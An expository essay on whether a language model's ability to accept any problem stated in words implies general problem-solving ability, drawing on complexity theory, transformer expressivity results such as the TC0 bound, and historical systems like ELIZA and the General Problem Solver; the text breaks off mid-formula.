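# Does accepting any problem in natural language imply general problem-solving ability?

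## The question and the concepts needed to answer it

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces text. People can put almost any problem into words, so they can give such a model almost any problem, such as a tax question, a proof, or a chess position written out square by square. An older, narrower program, such as one that plays chess, accepts only chess positions, so anyone who tries to enter a crossword clue sees its limits immediately. A language model has no such visible limit on the problems it accepts, and many people conclude from this that it can solve problems in general.

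A system has input universality if it accepts any problem that people can state in natural language, whether or not it can solve the problem. General problem-solving ability is harder to define, partly because people disagree about how much "general" covers, and partly because the term combines several questions. An example helps separate them. Suppose five numbered cups stand in a row. Someone types a list of a thousand shuffles, each specifying which cup goes to which place, and asks a model whether the cups end up in their original order.

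1. Can the system accept the problem? Yes, because the list of shuffles is text. Input universality covers this much and no more.
2. Could some setting of the model's weights solve it? The weights, also called parameters, are the adjustable numbers inside the model that fix how it turns input into output. Expressivity means which problems some setting of the weights could solve, whether or not training would find that setting.
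3. Would training find that setting? In the procedure that Quanta Magazine's *How Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Helps Neural Networks Compute* describes, developers start from random weights, have the model guess each next word in a mass of text, and adjust the weights slightly to bring the guesses closer to the real text. Learnability means which problems training on a feasible amount of data leads a model to solve.
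4. Does the trained system solve it within its budget? Computational capability is the set of problems that a given system solves correctly within a given budget of time, steps and tools.

If no setting of the weights solves a problem, training cannot find one, which is why Strobl, Merrill and colleagues, in *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?*, call expressivity a prerequisite for trainability. Even if some setting of the weights solves the cup problem, training may never find it, and a trained model that handles a thousand shuffles may still run out of steps on a million. A model that can write and run a short program can also use whatever that program computes, so a limit on the weights alone does not necessarily limit the whole system.

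### How a model turns text into an answer

Essentially all large language models in use are transformers, a type of neural network that researchers at Google introduced in 2017. A transformer works on tokens, which are pieces of text, often parts of words. It turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and adds a second vector that encodes the token's position in the text. The vectors then go through a stack of layers, each of which takes in and puts out one vector per token. Each layer has two parts, attention and a feed-forward network.

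Attention moves information between positions. In the standard definition, which Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, set out, the layer multiplies each token's vector by three matrices of weights and so obtains three new vectors: a query q, a key k and a value v. The score of position j for position i is

s(i, j) = q(i) · k(j) / √d

where d is the length of the key vectors. A function named softmax turns the scores into shares that add up to 1, by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the total. Scores of 2, 1 and 0, for instance, become shares of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Position i then receives the sum of all the value vectors, each multiplied by its share. If the query at the word "it" matches the key at "cup" a few words earlier, most of what arrives at "it" comes from "cup". In models that write text, a position can draw only on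 itself and on earlier positions. The feed-forward network then transforms the vector at each position separately, with the same weights everywhere.

After the last layer, the model converts the final position's vector into a probability for every possible token, and one token becomes the output. This run from the input to one new token is a single pass. Developers fix the number of layers when they build the model, so a ten-word question and a hundred-page document go through the same number. The longer text requires more arithmetic because there are more pairs of positions to score, but the model does that arithmetic in parallel. The serial depth, which is the length of the longest sequence of operations in which each must wait for the one before, therefore stays the same if adding up a whole row of numbers counts as one operation.

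To write a second token, the model appends the first to its own input and runs again. As a rule, with F(w) for the token that the model produces from the text w:

w₀ = w, and wᵢ = wᵢ₋₁ followed by F(wᵢ₋₁)

A chain of thought is a series of tokens that the model writes in this way as working notes before its answer. For the cups, the notes could record the order after every shuffle, so that each entry depends only on the previous entry and one more shuffle. Each pass can start only after the previous one has produced its token, so serial depth grows with the length of the notes. If a model with L layers writes t tokens, the computation can run through a sequence of up to t × L layers.

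The step budget is the number of chain-of-thought tokens that the model may write. Theorists often give it as a function of the input length n, because longer inputs tend to need more steps. Quanta Magazine gives the example of school addition, where two 20-digit numbers take twice as many column additions as two 10-digit numbers. A fixed budget of fifty steps is enough for short sums but not for long ones, whereas a budget of n steps grows with the input.

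### What a complexity class is

Complexity theory is the branch of computer science that sorts problems by the resources needed to solve them. Theorists use the word "problem" more narrowly than people do in everyday speech. Multiplication is a problem, and "what is 7 × 8?" is one of its infinitely many instances. A method solves a problem only if it gives the right answer on every instance. Theorists usually recast problems as yes-or-no questions, such as whether a given digit of the product is a 1. A complexity class is the set of all problems that some method solves within a stated limit on a resource such as time, memory or serial depth.

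The limit is a function of n because a limit in seconds would depend as much on the machine as on the problem, whereas the rate of growth is the same on a faster machine. At n = 100, a method that takes n² steps needs 10,000 steps. A method that tries every combination of 100 yes-or-no choices needs 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, and no faster chip can make up the difference. "Polynomial" means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³.

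The theory allows inputs of any length, but real models have a maximum; Kolaitis and Sengupta give 256,000 tokens as an example. Strobl and colleagues reply that the maximum keeps rising, and that fixing it would make the theory useless, because every problem would shrink to a finite list of cases that a large enough table could answer, and many of the classes would merge into one. The second reply seems stronger, since a table for all 100-bit inputs would need about 10³⁰ rows, and its existence on paper is no guide to what anybody could build. Even so, when the theory shows that a method must fail on long enough inputs, we still don't know whether the failures start at length fifty or fifty million.

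### From TC0 to P

Circuits define the two lowest classes in the usual ordering. A circuit is a diagram of gates, each of which computes one bit from other bits. An AND gate gives 1 if all its inputs are 1, an OR gate gives 1 if at least one is, and a NOT gate flips its single input. A majority gate gives 1 if more than half of its inputs are 1. The size of a circuit is its number of gates, which measures the total work, and its depth is the length of the longest path from input to output, which measures serial depth. A circuit has a fixed number of inputs, so solving a problem takes a family of circuits, one for each input length n. Theorists usually also require that a simple rule generate the family, a condition called uniformity. Without it, the circuit for each length could have the answers built in, even for some problems that no program can solve.

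TC0 is the class of problems solvable by circuits of fixed depth and polynomial size with AND, OR, NOT and majority gates, where a gate may have any number of inputs. For example, one majority gate can determine whether more than half of the ballots in a vote are in favour, however many there are. Sorting a list and multiplying two long numbers are also in TC0. Theorists have placed a transformer's single pass within TC0, under assumptions about its arithmetic.

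NC1 limits circuits to polynomial size and two-input gates but lets their depth grow with the logarithm of n. Tracking the five cups is in NC1 because a circuit can merge the first and second shuffles into one equivalent shuffle while it merges the third and fourth, and so on down the list. Each round halves the list, so a thousand shuffles take ten rounds to reduce to one, and doubling the list adds only one more round.

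Logarithmic space, or L, limits memory instead of depth. The method can reread its input but not alter it, and its scratch space grows only with the logarithm of n. One example problem is deciding whether any route connects two stations on a railway map where every line runs both ways. On a map with a million stations, each station's number takes about 20 binary digits, so the method can store a handful of station numbers but not a list of the stations it has already visited. The computer scientist Omer Reingold proved that, surprisingly, this is enough memory to solve the problem.

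P contains every problem solvable in a number of steps polynomial in n. One example is deciding whether a given set of grammar rules can produce a given sentence. A standard method finds which short stretches of the sentence the rules can produce, then builds longer stretches from them until it has covered the whole sentence.

Each class contains the ones before it. With AC0, which is TC0 without the majority gates, at the bottom, the order is

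AC0 ⊊ TC0 ⊆ NC1 ⊆ L ⊆ P

Only the first inclusion has been proved strict. Polynomial-size circuits of fixed depth cannot compute the majority of their inputs using only AND, OR and NOT gates, so AC0 is smaller than TC0. Theorists believe the other inclusions are strict too. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) describes the separation of TC0 from NC1 as widely believed but unproven, and Kolaitis and Sengupta point out that nobody has even ruled out that TC0 equals P. Known techniques are far from proving these separations. According to *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs* (2026), researchers lack strong lower bounds even for threshold circuits of depth three (threshold gates generalize majority gates).

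Many impossibility claims are conditional for this reason. The cup problem is complete for NC1, which means that every problem in NC1 translates into it by a simple rule. If fixed-depth circuits with majority gates could solve it, they could solve everything in NC1, and TC0 would equal NC1. So the claim that these circuits cannot track the cups is true if and only if TC0 is smaller than NC1, which researchers believe but have not proved. Grammar checking, with the rulebook as part of the input, is likewise complete for P, so these circuits can solve it only if TC0 equals P.

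A few unconditional results exist, but none closes these gaps. One concerns the permanent of a square table of numbers, which is computed by picking one entry from each row so that no two share a column, multiplying the picks, and adding up the products over all possible ways of picking. Strobl and colleagues list the permanent among the problems known to lie outside uniform TC0, but nobody knows whether it is in P, so this does not separate TC0 from P. In November 2026 Anthropic published a computer-checked proof that circuits built only from additions and multiplications need more than polynomial size to compute the permanent. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow, in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), calls this the year's most important result in the field so far, but adds that it supplies no technique for separating the traditional classes, since these algebraic circuits could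 be much weaker than ordinary ones.

### Undecidable problems, and hard problems with easy cases

NP is the class of problems whose solutions can be checked quickly. Some of these problems appear to lie outside P. In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Fortnow gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Anybody can check a proposed group, but nobody knows a way to find one that is significantly faster than trying every group of 300. Whether P equals NP is still an open question.

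The friends problem is at least decidable, meaning that some program always stops with the right answer, however long that takes. For an undecidable problem, no such program exists. The classic example is the halting problem, the problem of determining from a program's text whether it will ever stop running. Even a Turing-complete system, which can carry out any computation a computer could if given unlimited steps and memory, cannot decide it. Rice's theorem extends this undecidability to every non-trivial question about what a program computes.

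All of these classifications concern the worst case. A problem counts as hard if every efficient method fails on some inputs, and those inputs may be rare or contrived. Many programs obviously halt, and their programmers can explain why. In Computational Complexity's *AI and Intro Theory* (2025), Fortnow notes that current tools often solve, or approximate well, many practical instances of problems such as finding the shortest tour through a list of cities. The tour problem is NP-complete, so a fast method for all its instances would give a fast method for everything in NP. He also thinks it possible that P differs from NP while solvers and neural nets "work just fine on the problems we actually care about".

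A problem's worst case can be harder than its typical case, which weakens inferences from one to the other. Even if a proof shows that no transformer solves a problem on all inputs, some transformer may still handle nearly every input its users send. Conversely, a model that answers a thousand sampled instances correctly has not been shown to solve the problem on all inputs, because the sample may have missed the hard ones. Which inputs are typical also depends on where they come from. A delivery company does not choose its routes for being hard to plan, whereas cipher designers look for problems whose randomly drawn instances are hard.

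## What follows logically from accepting any problem

In 1950 the British mathematician Alan Turing, in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, proposed a game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with two hidden players, one of them a machine, and has to tell which is which. Turing thought that questions and answers would suit almost any of "the fields of human endeavour that we wish to include". In the paper's sample exchange, the respondent accepts three problems but solves only one. It declines to write a sonnet on the Forth Bridge, finds the checkmate in a chess endgame, and after thirty seconds gives the sum of 34957 and 70764 as 105621 instead of 105721. Turing may have planted the error, since a machine that was too good at arithmetic would give itself away.

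For decades afterwards, most language software had no such single channel. A program that judged film reviews produced one of two labels, while a program that answered questions about a passage marked where in the passage the answer began and ended. In 2018 Bryan McCann and colleagues at Salesforce, in *The Natural Language Decathlon*, recast ten tasks as questions about a given text, such as "What is the summary?", and trained one network on all ten. A year later Colin Raffel and colleagues at Google introduced T5, a transformer that takes text as input and produces text as output for every task. A prefix such as "translate English to German:" tells it which task to do. Even when rating the similarity of two sentences, T5 writes the score as text, for example "2.6". The format therefore allows any text as an answer, even "hamburger" where only "true" or "false" would make sense.

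GPT-3, which Tom Brown and colleagues at OpenAI presented in 2020, did not need separate training for each task. The user described the task in the prompt, usually with a few solved examples. The cognitive scientist Thomas McCoy and colleagues later noted that people can frame almost any task this way. GPT-3 accepted additions of any of the lengths tested, but it got all the two-digit ones right, about 80% of the three-digit ones and about 9% of the five-digit ones. Later models accept the same questions and add far more accurately.

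### Why the deduction fails

A deduction is valid only if its conclusion is true in every possible case where its premise is true, so one counterexample is enough to refute "this system accepts every problem, so it can solve every problem". How convincing the counterexample is depends on what "accepts" means, so it helps to start with the loosest meaning and tighten it.

A program that prints "I don't know" whatever the user types can take in tax questions, chess positions and unproved conjectures, but it solves nothing except oddities such as "What does this program print?" So accepting any problem doesn't imply general problem-solving ability, or even the ability to solve a fair number of problems. Someone might object that this program ignores problems rather than accepting them. We can therefore suppose that a system accepts a problem only if its reply depends on what the user wrote.

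*ELIZA* (Weizenbaum, 1966) describes a conversation program that accepts any problem in natural language. The program scans the user's sentence for keywords. Each keyword has templates for cutting the sentence into parts and rules for building a reply from them. For example, the template (0 YOU 0 ME), where 0 stands for any number of words, cuts "It seems that you hate me" into "It seems that", "you", "hate" and "me". The matching rule puts the third part into a new sentence, "What makes you think I hate you". If ELIZA finds no keyword, it prints a remark without content or returns to something from earlier in the conversation, so it always has a reply.

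Another of Weizenbaum's example rules replaces "I am" with "How long have you been" and keeps whatever words follow. If a user types "I am unable to factor 391", the rule produces "How long have you been unable to factor 391". The reply depends on the input but does not help the user find the factors.

Weizenbaum had ELIZA imitate a psychotherapist because a therapist can seem to know almost nothing about the world without arousing suspicion. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the therapist answers "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes that the therapist has a purpose in asking. Weizenbaum stressed that this assumption comes from the patient. The published conversation with ELIZA was genuine. *ELIZA Reanimated* (2025) reports that the restored original code reproduced it except in two places. A person who infers broad ability from a language model's fluent reply may be making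 a similar assumption, although modern models, unlike ELIZA, often do have the knowledge.

Finally, suppose a system accepts a problem only if it understands exactly what the problem asks. Accepting a problem still does not imply being able to solve it. Any programmer can understand the halting problem, which asks whether a given program will ever stop running on a given input, but no algorithm can solve it for every program and input.

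Suppose a program H solves the problem. Given a program text p and an input x, H always finishes and correctly prints either "stops" or "runs forever". We can then write a second program, D, that takes a program text p and runs H on p with p itself as the input. If H prints "stops", D enters an endless loop, and if H prints "runs forever", D stops. Let d be the text of D, and suppose we run D on d.

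- If H prints "stops" for D running on d, then D loops forever, so H was wrong.
- If H prints "runs forever", then D stops, so H was wrong.

H fails in both cases, so no such program exists. The proof does not depend on how H works, so H could be a language model with fixed weights and fixed random choices, plus a routine to read off its answer. D would need only a few more lines of code.

The halting problem refutes only the literal claim that if a system accepts any problem, it can solve every problem. People can't solve the halting problem in general either, and nobody who calls a system general means that it decides undecidable questions. Turing made a similar point later in the 1950 paper, where he wrote that such theorems limit every particular machine but that nobody has proved the human intellect is free of the same limits. ELIZA and the program that prints "I don't know" refute both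 the literal claim and the more modest claim that such a system has human-like breadth.

### Stating a problem and supplying a procedure

A problem statement specifies what would count as an answer. "Find two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 391" lets anyone check that 17 and 23 are an answer, but it contains no method for finding them. One procedure for finding them is to divide 391 by 2, then by 3, and so on until a division leaves no remainder.

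Computers were universal in one sense long before language models existed. Turing explained that one digital computer, with enough storage and speed, can mimic any machine that moves in distinct steps. So there is no need to build a new machine for each computing job, but somebody must still program the computer for each one. A language model accepts any specification, rather than any procedure as an ordinary computer does. This is far more convenient for the user, but the user or the model must still supply the procedure. The user can put it in the prompt, which is how theorists have shown that prompting can be Turing-complete. Otherwise the model has to carry the procedure in its weights or work one out while it answers.

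Trying every candidate works for any problem that has a solution and a reliable check, but it is slow. In *Elements of a Theory of Human Problem Solving*, Newell, Shaw and Simon (1958) compared exhaustive search with their Logic Theorist, a program that used rules of thumb to look for proofs in elementary logic. They estimated that their best exhaustive method would need hundreds or even thousands of years to prove theorems that the Logic Theorist proved in a few minutes.

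The Logic Theorist proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in a chapter of *Principia Mathematica*, Whitehead and Russell's treatise on the foundations of mathematics. For one theorem, its success depended on what it had besides the statement of the problem. It proved that theorem in about ten seconds with all the earlier theorems in memory, and in fifteen minutes with the axioms and a single helpful theorem. With the axioms alone, it found no proof of the same theorem.

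### The General Problem Solver

All the Logic Theorist's methods were specific to logic. In 1957 Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon began work on a successor, the General Problem Solver (GPS), which was meant to apply a few methods to many kinds of task. Peter Norvig's textbook chapter *GPS* describes the vision as one program that could solve any problem, given a suitable description of it. Lee Spector's *Planning* quotes Simon's prediction that "in a visible future" machines would handle the same range of problems as the human mind.

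GPS needed a problem described by a starting state, a goal state, a set of operators that change one state into another, a way to compute the differences between two states, and a table showing which operators reduce which differences. Such a description is very different from a paragraph of English. GPS used the description to do means-ends analysis, which *In Pursuit of Mind* (John Laird and Paul Rosenbloom, 1992) illustrates with a trip from an office in Pittsburgh to one in Menlo Park, California.

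1. Compare the current state with the goal. The main difference is more than 2,000 miles.
2. Choose the operator that best reduces this difference, which here is a flight.
3. Apply the operator if possible. The traveller can't board yet, being neither at the airport nor in possession of a ticket.
4. Treat the obstacle as a new problem and return to step 1, with the goal of being at the airport with a ticket.

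The same loop works on logic. In one test problem, GPS had to turn "R and (not-P implies Q)" into "(Q or P) and R". The R is on the wrong side, so one operator swaps the two halves. The left half now has "implies" where the goal has "or", so another operator rewrites "not-P implies Q" as "P or Q". Swapping P and Q then gives "(Q or P) and R".

*A Guide to the General Problem-Solver Program GPS-2-2* (Newell, 1963) shows how much work the description took. The program had a subject-independent core, and each class of problems needed an extra part with its own data and routines. This version had two finished parts, one for symbolic logic and one for the missionaries and cannibals puzzle. The core took up about 4,700 words of computer memory, and the logic part added another 2,100, nearly half the size of the core. By 1969 George Ernst and Newell had run a later version on eleven kinds of task,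 including symbolic integration, the Tower of Hanoi and parsing simple sentences.

Progress then stalled, partly because of the search method. According to Laird and Rosenbloom, the routines of GPS ignored the wider context and could pursue one approach ever further. People solving puzzles such as DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT, where each letter stands for a digit, often chose a step because of a particular fact about the columns rather than because it reduced a difference from the goal. The other weakness was that a programmer had to formulate every problem by deciding which operators and features mattered, so GPS never had to make the choice that Laird and Rosenbloom regard as a key insight in solving any problem. Much of the field turned instead to expert systems, which relied on specialised knowledge of a single domain.

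In the missionaries puzzle, the programmer contributed a representation that is easy to search. Three missionaries and three cannibals must cross a river in a boat that holds two, and the cannibals must never outnumber the missionaries on either bank. A programmer can reduce each state to the number of missionaries on the first bank, the number of cannibals there, and whether the boat is there. That leaves at most 32 combinations, few enough to search by hand. In *Relations Between Representations of Problems*, John McCarthy (1970) observed that problems arise naturally as sentences but that search often works better on a representation like this one, and he tried to formalise the step from one to the other. The step is harder than it looks because the English version leaves assumptions unstated. For example, McCarthy later pointed out that it doesn't rule out a bridge upstream.

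Language models can often take this step themselves by reading the puzzle in English and writing down the three numbers or a program that searches them. That removes one of the obstacles that stopped GPS. But a system that accepts problems in plain English still needs a method for solving them, since either property can occur without the other. ELIZA accepted nearly any sentence and had no method for solving anything. GPS had a fairly general method, though it accepted almost no problems as people state them.

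### Can people put every problem into words?

The premise that any problem can be stated in natural language is false in the complexity theorist's sense of "problem", which covers every way of assigning yes or no to the whole numbers. Nearly all of these problems have no statement in any language, because every finite text can go on one numbered list, and Georg Cantor's diagonal argument shows that no such list can include every assignment. This matters little in practice, since nobody gives a computer a problem that has no finite description.

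Tacit skill looks like a more serious exception, but it limits people's ability to describe procedures more than their ability to state problems. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi argued that people know more than they can tell, using cycling as an example. A cyclist stays upright by steering in the direction of the fall, along a curve whose sharpness, for a given tilt, is inversely proportional to the square of the speed. Cyclists do this without knowing the rule, and learning the rule doesn't teach anyone to ride. Yet the problem is easy to state: ride to the end of the street without falling.

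Sometimes the standard of success is tacit as well. A cook who wants a soup to taste like a grandmother's can recognise the right taste but can't describe it well enough for someone else to check the soup. A perceptual question such as "Is this my sister?" can be stated completely in text, because a photograph can be written as a few million numbers. But no person could answer the question from those numbers, and a model trained on prose might not be able to either.

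A system can accept a physical task stated in language without being able to do it. "Fold this shirt" is a clear request, but a text reply won't fold the shirt unless it controls a machine with hands. Turing deliberately excluded such tasks from his test because he did not wish to penalise a machine for failing to "shine in beauty competitions" or a man for losing a race against an aeroplane. That was reasonable for a test of thinking, but if general problem solving includes nursing or plumbing, demonstrating it requires evidence from outside the conversation.

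### What survives as a probable inference

Accepting any problem does not imply general problem-solving ability, but it is some evidence of breadth, because a system must accept text problems from many fields before it can solve them. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 of 1,000 programs accept any text, and that 5 of those 100 solve problems in many fields. Learning that a program accepts any text then raises the probability that it has this broad ability from 0.5% to 5%, so it probably still lacks it. The evidence weakens as text boxes become easier to add, because more programs without broad ability will accept any text.

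How developers trained the system is stronger evidence. If they trained 20 of the 100 programs on large and varied collections of text, and all 5 broad ones are among those 20, a program trained this way has a 25% probability of being broad, up from 5% for the whole group. Such a connection is to be expected because text from many fields includes proofs, recipes, legal opinions and computer code, and a model can often predict the next token better if it can work out part of the answer. To predict what follows "34957 + 70764 =", it helps to be able to add. ELIZA had no such training. The same reasoning is the most charitable reading of the European Commission's approach, which treats the ability to generate language, together with a large amount of training compute, as a sign that a model is general.

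However, training most strongly favors skills that improve many predictions. A skill that improves one prediction in a billion hardly changes the total error, so training may not produce it, even if the problems that need it are easy to state.

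## Theorems about a transformer that answers at once

Theorists know most about a transformer's expressivity when the model must answer at once, with its first output token, so that the whole computation is a single pass. In the cup example, the model reads a list of n rearrangements of five cups and must reply "yes" if the cups end in their original order and "no" if they don't.

A person would keep the current order in mind and update it for each of the n rearrangements. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so when n is large it must process many rearrangements at the same time. Apparently only some problems can be solved this way.

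### The TC0 bound

*The Parallelism Tradeoff* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022) proves the central result, which applies to any transformer that has a fixed number of layers and uses at most c × log₂ n bits for each internal number, where n is the number of input tokens and c is a constant. Every yes-or-no problem that such a transformer decides in a single pass is in TC0.

This precision is enough to identify any position in the text, since numbering a thousand tokens takes 10 bits and a million takes 20, but not to store a long text in one vector without loss. Some earlier proofs that transformers are Turing-complete assumed infinitely precise numbers, which no computer has.

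The proof builds a circuit that imitates the transformer layer by layer. Its main tool is a lookup table. Ten bits have 1,024 possible values, so a circuit can have one AND gate for each value, which outputs 1 when the input is exactly that value. Each output bit has an OR gate connected to the AND gates for the values that should make that bit 1. The depth is three, counting the NOT gates at the front. For c × log₂ n bits, the table has n^c rows, which is still polynomial, so a polynomial-size circuit of depth three can compute any function of that few bits.

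One transformer layer then becomes five pieces of circuit:

1. For every pair of positions, a table gives the attention score (depth 3).
2. For every position, the circuit adds up its n scores (depth a).
3. A table divides each score by that total and multiplies the result by the other position's vector (depth 3).
4. The circuit adds up the n weighted vectors (depth a).
5. A table gives the output of the feed-forward network (depth 3).

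The circuit handles all positions in parallel, so one layer costs a depth of 9 + 2a. Turning the tokens into vectors at the start costs another 3. For a transformer with L layers,

depth = 3 + (9 + 2a) × L

A longer input makes this circuit larger but no deeper, provided that a, the depth needed to add n short numbers, does not grow either. The circuit needs majority gates to keep that depth fixed, because adding n numbers involves counting how many of n bits are 1. Circuits of fixed depth and polynomial size can do that with majority gates but not with AND, OR and NOT gates alone.

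The argument covers every setting of the weights because it does not depend on what the scores or the feed-forward network compute. It depends mainly on the transformer working in parallel. Merrill and Sabharwal speculate that any equally parallel architecture will have a similar limit. If they are right, developers can't easily avoid the limit by giving up parallelism, because they need it to train models at a very large scale.

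Merrill and Sabharwal showed that a program with very little memory can write out the circuit for each n. *A Logic for Expressing Log-Precision Transformers* (2022) improved this to a program that needs only logarithmic time, which makes the circuits equivalent to sentences in a logic with phrases like "for more than half of the positions". A transformer on paper uses real numbers, so the theorem's reliance on rounding left a possible gap. Chiang's *Transformers in DLOGTIME-Uniform TC0* (2024) largely closed that gap by showing that the bound still holds if the number of bits grows as a polynomial in n, so a thousand-token input could involve numbers a million bits long.

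The theorem is about exact answers on inputs of every length. A transformer can still solve a problem outside TC0 on all inputs up to some length, as Merrill and Sabharwal point out. Their proof also no longer applies once a model rereads its own output.

### Hard attention, parity and constant precision

With only two cups, each entry in the list either swaps them or leaves them alone, and they end in their original order if the number of swaps is even. Computer scientists call this problem parity and write the list as a string of 1s and 0s. Parity is not in AC0, but it is in TC0, because majority gates can count the 1s and a table can map each count to odd or even.

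Hahn (2019), in *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models*, proved that no transformer with hard attention computes parity. Hard attention is a simplification in which each position takes information only from the single position with the highest score. In the proof, fixing a small fraction of the entries in the right way gives them such high scores that the first layer ignores almost everything else. Once this has been done for every layer, the model's answer depends on at most a constant number of the remaining entries, however long the list is. A long enough list therefore has an unfixed entry that doesn't affect the model's answer. Changing that entry from "leave" to "swap" changes the correct answer, so the model must be wrong in one of the two cases.

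The same method shows that hard attention cannot check whether brackets match. It cannot prove such a limit for easier questions, such as whether the list contains any swap, because the model can attend to a swap if there is one. Kolaitis and Sengupta report that everything hard attention can decide is in AC0. If tied positions share the attention equally instead, the model can compute averages again, and the limit goes back up to TC0.

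Real models use softmax, which always gives every position some attention, and a softmax transformer can compute parity. Chiang and Cholak (2022), in *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, wrote down the weights of a two-layer transformer that does this.

1. The first layer gives every position an equal share of attention. The average that results is k/n.
2. The feed-forward network compares k/n with each position's own number, i/n, and marks the position where i = k.
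3. The second layer has two attention heads, which are copies of the attention mechanism that run side by side. One favours odd positions and the other favours even ones. The difference between their results reveals whether the marked position is odd.

Chiang and Cholak ran this model on strings of up to 1,000 symbols and it made no mistakes, but its margins are tiny. For even n, the number that decides the answer is about 2/n² in size, so at n = 100 the model gives the right answer a probability of roughly 0.50004 or 0.50005. This fits a lemma in Hahn's paper that changing one symbol moves the output of a softmax transformer by at most an amount proportional to 1/n. The lemma limits the model's confidence, but the model still answers correctly whenever it gives the right answer a probability above one half. Chiang and Cholak also showed that layer normalization, a standard step that rescales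 vectors to a common size, can make the confidence as high as desired without the small constant that programmers normally add for numerical stability.

The remaining weakness was that the position numbers i/n change with the input length n. Kozachinskiy and Steifer (2025) removed it in *A completely uniform transformer for parity*, using a three-layer softmax transformer whose weights and position vectors do not depend on n.

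The literature is confusing on this point. Hahn stated the limitation for soft and hard attention together in the abstract of the 2019 paper, without the extra conditions that the soft case requires. Strobl and colleagues remark in their survey that transformers probably cannot recognize parity in theory, although elsewhere they report Chiang and Cholak's construction and explain why it does not contradict Hahn's result. Trained transformers do tend to fail at parity, but that is evidence about what they learn rather than what a transformer can compute in theory.

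Constant precision, where numbers keep the same number of bits regardless of input length, also lowers the limit to AC0. This seems more realistic, since real models use 16-bit or 32-bit numbers, but it describes what happens on inputs so long that the model can no longer count accurately. In *Encoder–Decoder Transformers*, Ahvonen, Heiman and colleagues (2026) give the example of numbers with only three significant binary digits, where 9 rounds to 8, so counting by repeatedly adding 1 gets stuck at 8. They proved that, without position vectors, a constant-precision encoder–decoder transformer can recognize that a text contains exactly five a's but not that it contains more a's than b's. *Tighter Bounds on the Expressivity of Transformer Encoders* (2023) includes a related example. Recognizing a run of 0s followed by equally many 1s is in TC0 but cannot be expressed in the logic that describes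 constant-precision encoders.

With ordinary 32-bit numbers, which have 24 significant binary digits, the same kind of count stops increasing at about 17 million. This is far above the 256,000-token maximum that Kolaitis and Sengupta mention, so TC0 seems the better guide at realistic lengths for a model that does arithmetic at this precision.

### Hard-looking problems inside TC0

TC0 contains many problems that people find laborious, including sorting. A circuit can compare every pair of items at once and then count, for each item, how many others are smaller, which gives the item's place in the sorted list. Multiplying two long numbers amounts to adding many shifted copies of one of them, and majority gates can add them all in fixed depth. Chiang also lists division and, more surprisingly, the product of n numbers.

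The TC0 bound can't explain a failure at a task that is in TC0. Quanta Magazine's *Chatbot Software Begins to Face Fundamental Limitations* describes a test from early 2023 in which GPT-4 got only 4% of four-digit multiplications right. No theorem about TC0 explains that result, since multiplication is in TC0 and four digits is a short input.

Membership in TC0 doesn't guarantee that a transformer of practical size can solve a problem, because the known proof that transformers cover all of TC0 lets the vectors grow with the input. Merrill and Sabharwal prove a different positive result that bears directly on input universality. For any fixed depth, they construct a transformer that reads a description of a majority-gate circuit of that depth, along with an input, and computes the circuit's output. One setting of the weights can therefore carry out any sufficiently shallow procedure that a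 user writes into the prompt.

The same transformer can also accept a text description of a deeper circuit. But evaluating circuits of arbitrary depth is complete for P, so unless TC0 equals P, the transformer must get some of the deeper ones wrong, even though the user has supplied the whole procedure.

### Five cups

Majority gates are good at counting, and counting is enough for two cups. It isn't enough in general, because two lists can contain each rearrangement the same number of times but lead to different results if the order differs. Suppose A swaps the cups in places 1 and 2, and B swaps the cups in places 2 and 3. The cup that starts in place 1 ends in place 3 if A comes first, but in place 2 if B comes first.

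With three or four cups, the problem stays inside TC0, because rearrangements of so few cups break down into stages that each amount to counting in twos or threes. With five cups this breakdown no longer works, and the problem becomes complete for NC1, as the computer scientist David Barrington proved in the 1980s. Chiang notes that every problem a machine with a fixed number of states can solve in one reading from left to right is either complete for NC1 or in a class called ACC0, which lies within TC0.

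Ordinary language contains problems similar to the one with the cups. Strobl and colleagues mention phrases like "the child of the enemy of Ann", in which each added phrase shifts the reference from one person to another. Working out whether a formula made of "true", "false", "and", "or" and "not" is true is also complete for NC1, whereas checking that its brackets match is in TC0.

So if TC0 is smaller than NC1, no transformer covered by the theorem can track five cups through arbitrarily long lists in a single pass. That condition was still unproved when Kolaitis and Sengupta published their survey in August 2026, but such statements can now go out of date quickly. Aaronson (2026) reports in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* that in November OpenAI's AI proved a lower bound on the computation needed to multiply matrices. He had never expected proving such a bound to be much easier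 than separating P from NP. But that result concerns a different kind of computation and doesn't separate TC0 from NC1.

The theorem only concerns the worst case, but for the cups, a method that works on most random lists can be made to work on all lists. Given any list, one can insert a random rearrangement after each entry and the move that undoes it before the next entry, then merge each original entry with its new neighbours. The result is a completely random list that leads to the same final order, apart from the last random rearrangement, which is easy to undo. If a fixed-depth method gives the right final order for, say, 60% of random lists, repeating this process with fresh random choices and taking the most common answer makes it reliable on every list. So if fixed-depth circuits cannot track the cups, they also fail on a large share of random lists, once the lists are long enough.

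### A limit that needs no unproved assumption

Theorists proved unconditional limits for one-layer transformers fairly early. Chen, Peng and Wu (2024), in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, proved the first such limit for models with several layers. Their task is a chain of L lookups. The prompt contains L tables and a short query, and the entry found in each table determines where to look in the next one. The tables appear in reverse order, so the table the model needs last comes first.

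The order matters because chatbots are decoders, so each position can draw only on earlier positions. The model's processing of the table at the start therefore can't depend on which entry will matter later. Later positions have to look back for the information, and they can do so once per layer. Chen and colleagues treat the tables as players who exchange messages of limited length, one round per layer. They show that after every round, many different versions of the unused tables would have produced the same messages. After L rounds, the model still can't distinguish between versions of the last table that require different answers.

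The theorem states that a decoder with L layers fails at L lookups if

H × d × p ≤ n^(1/2^(4L))

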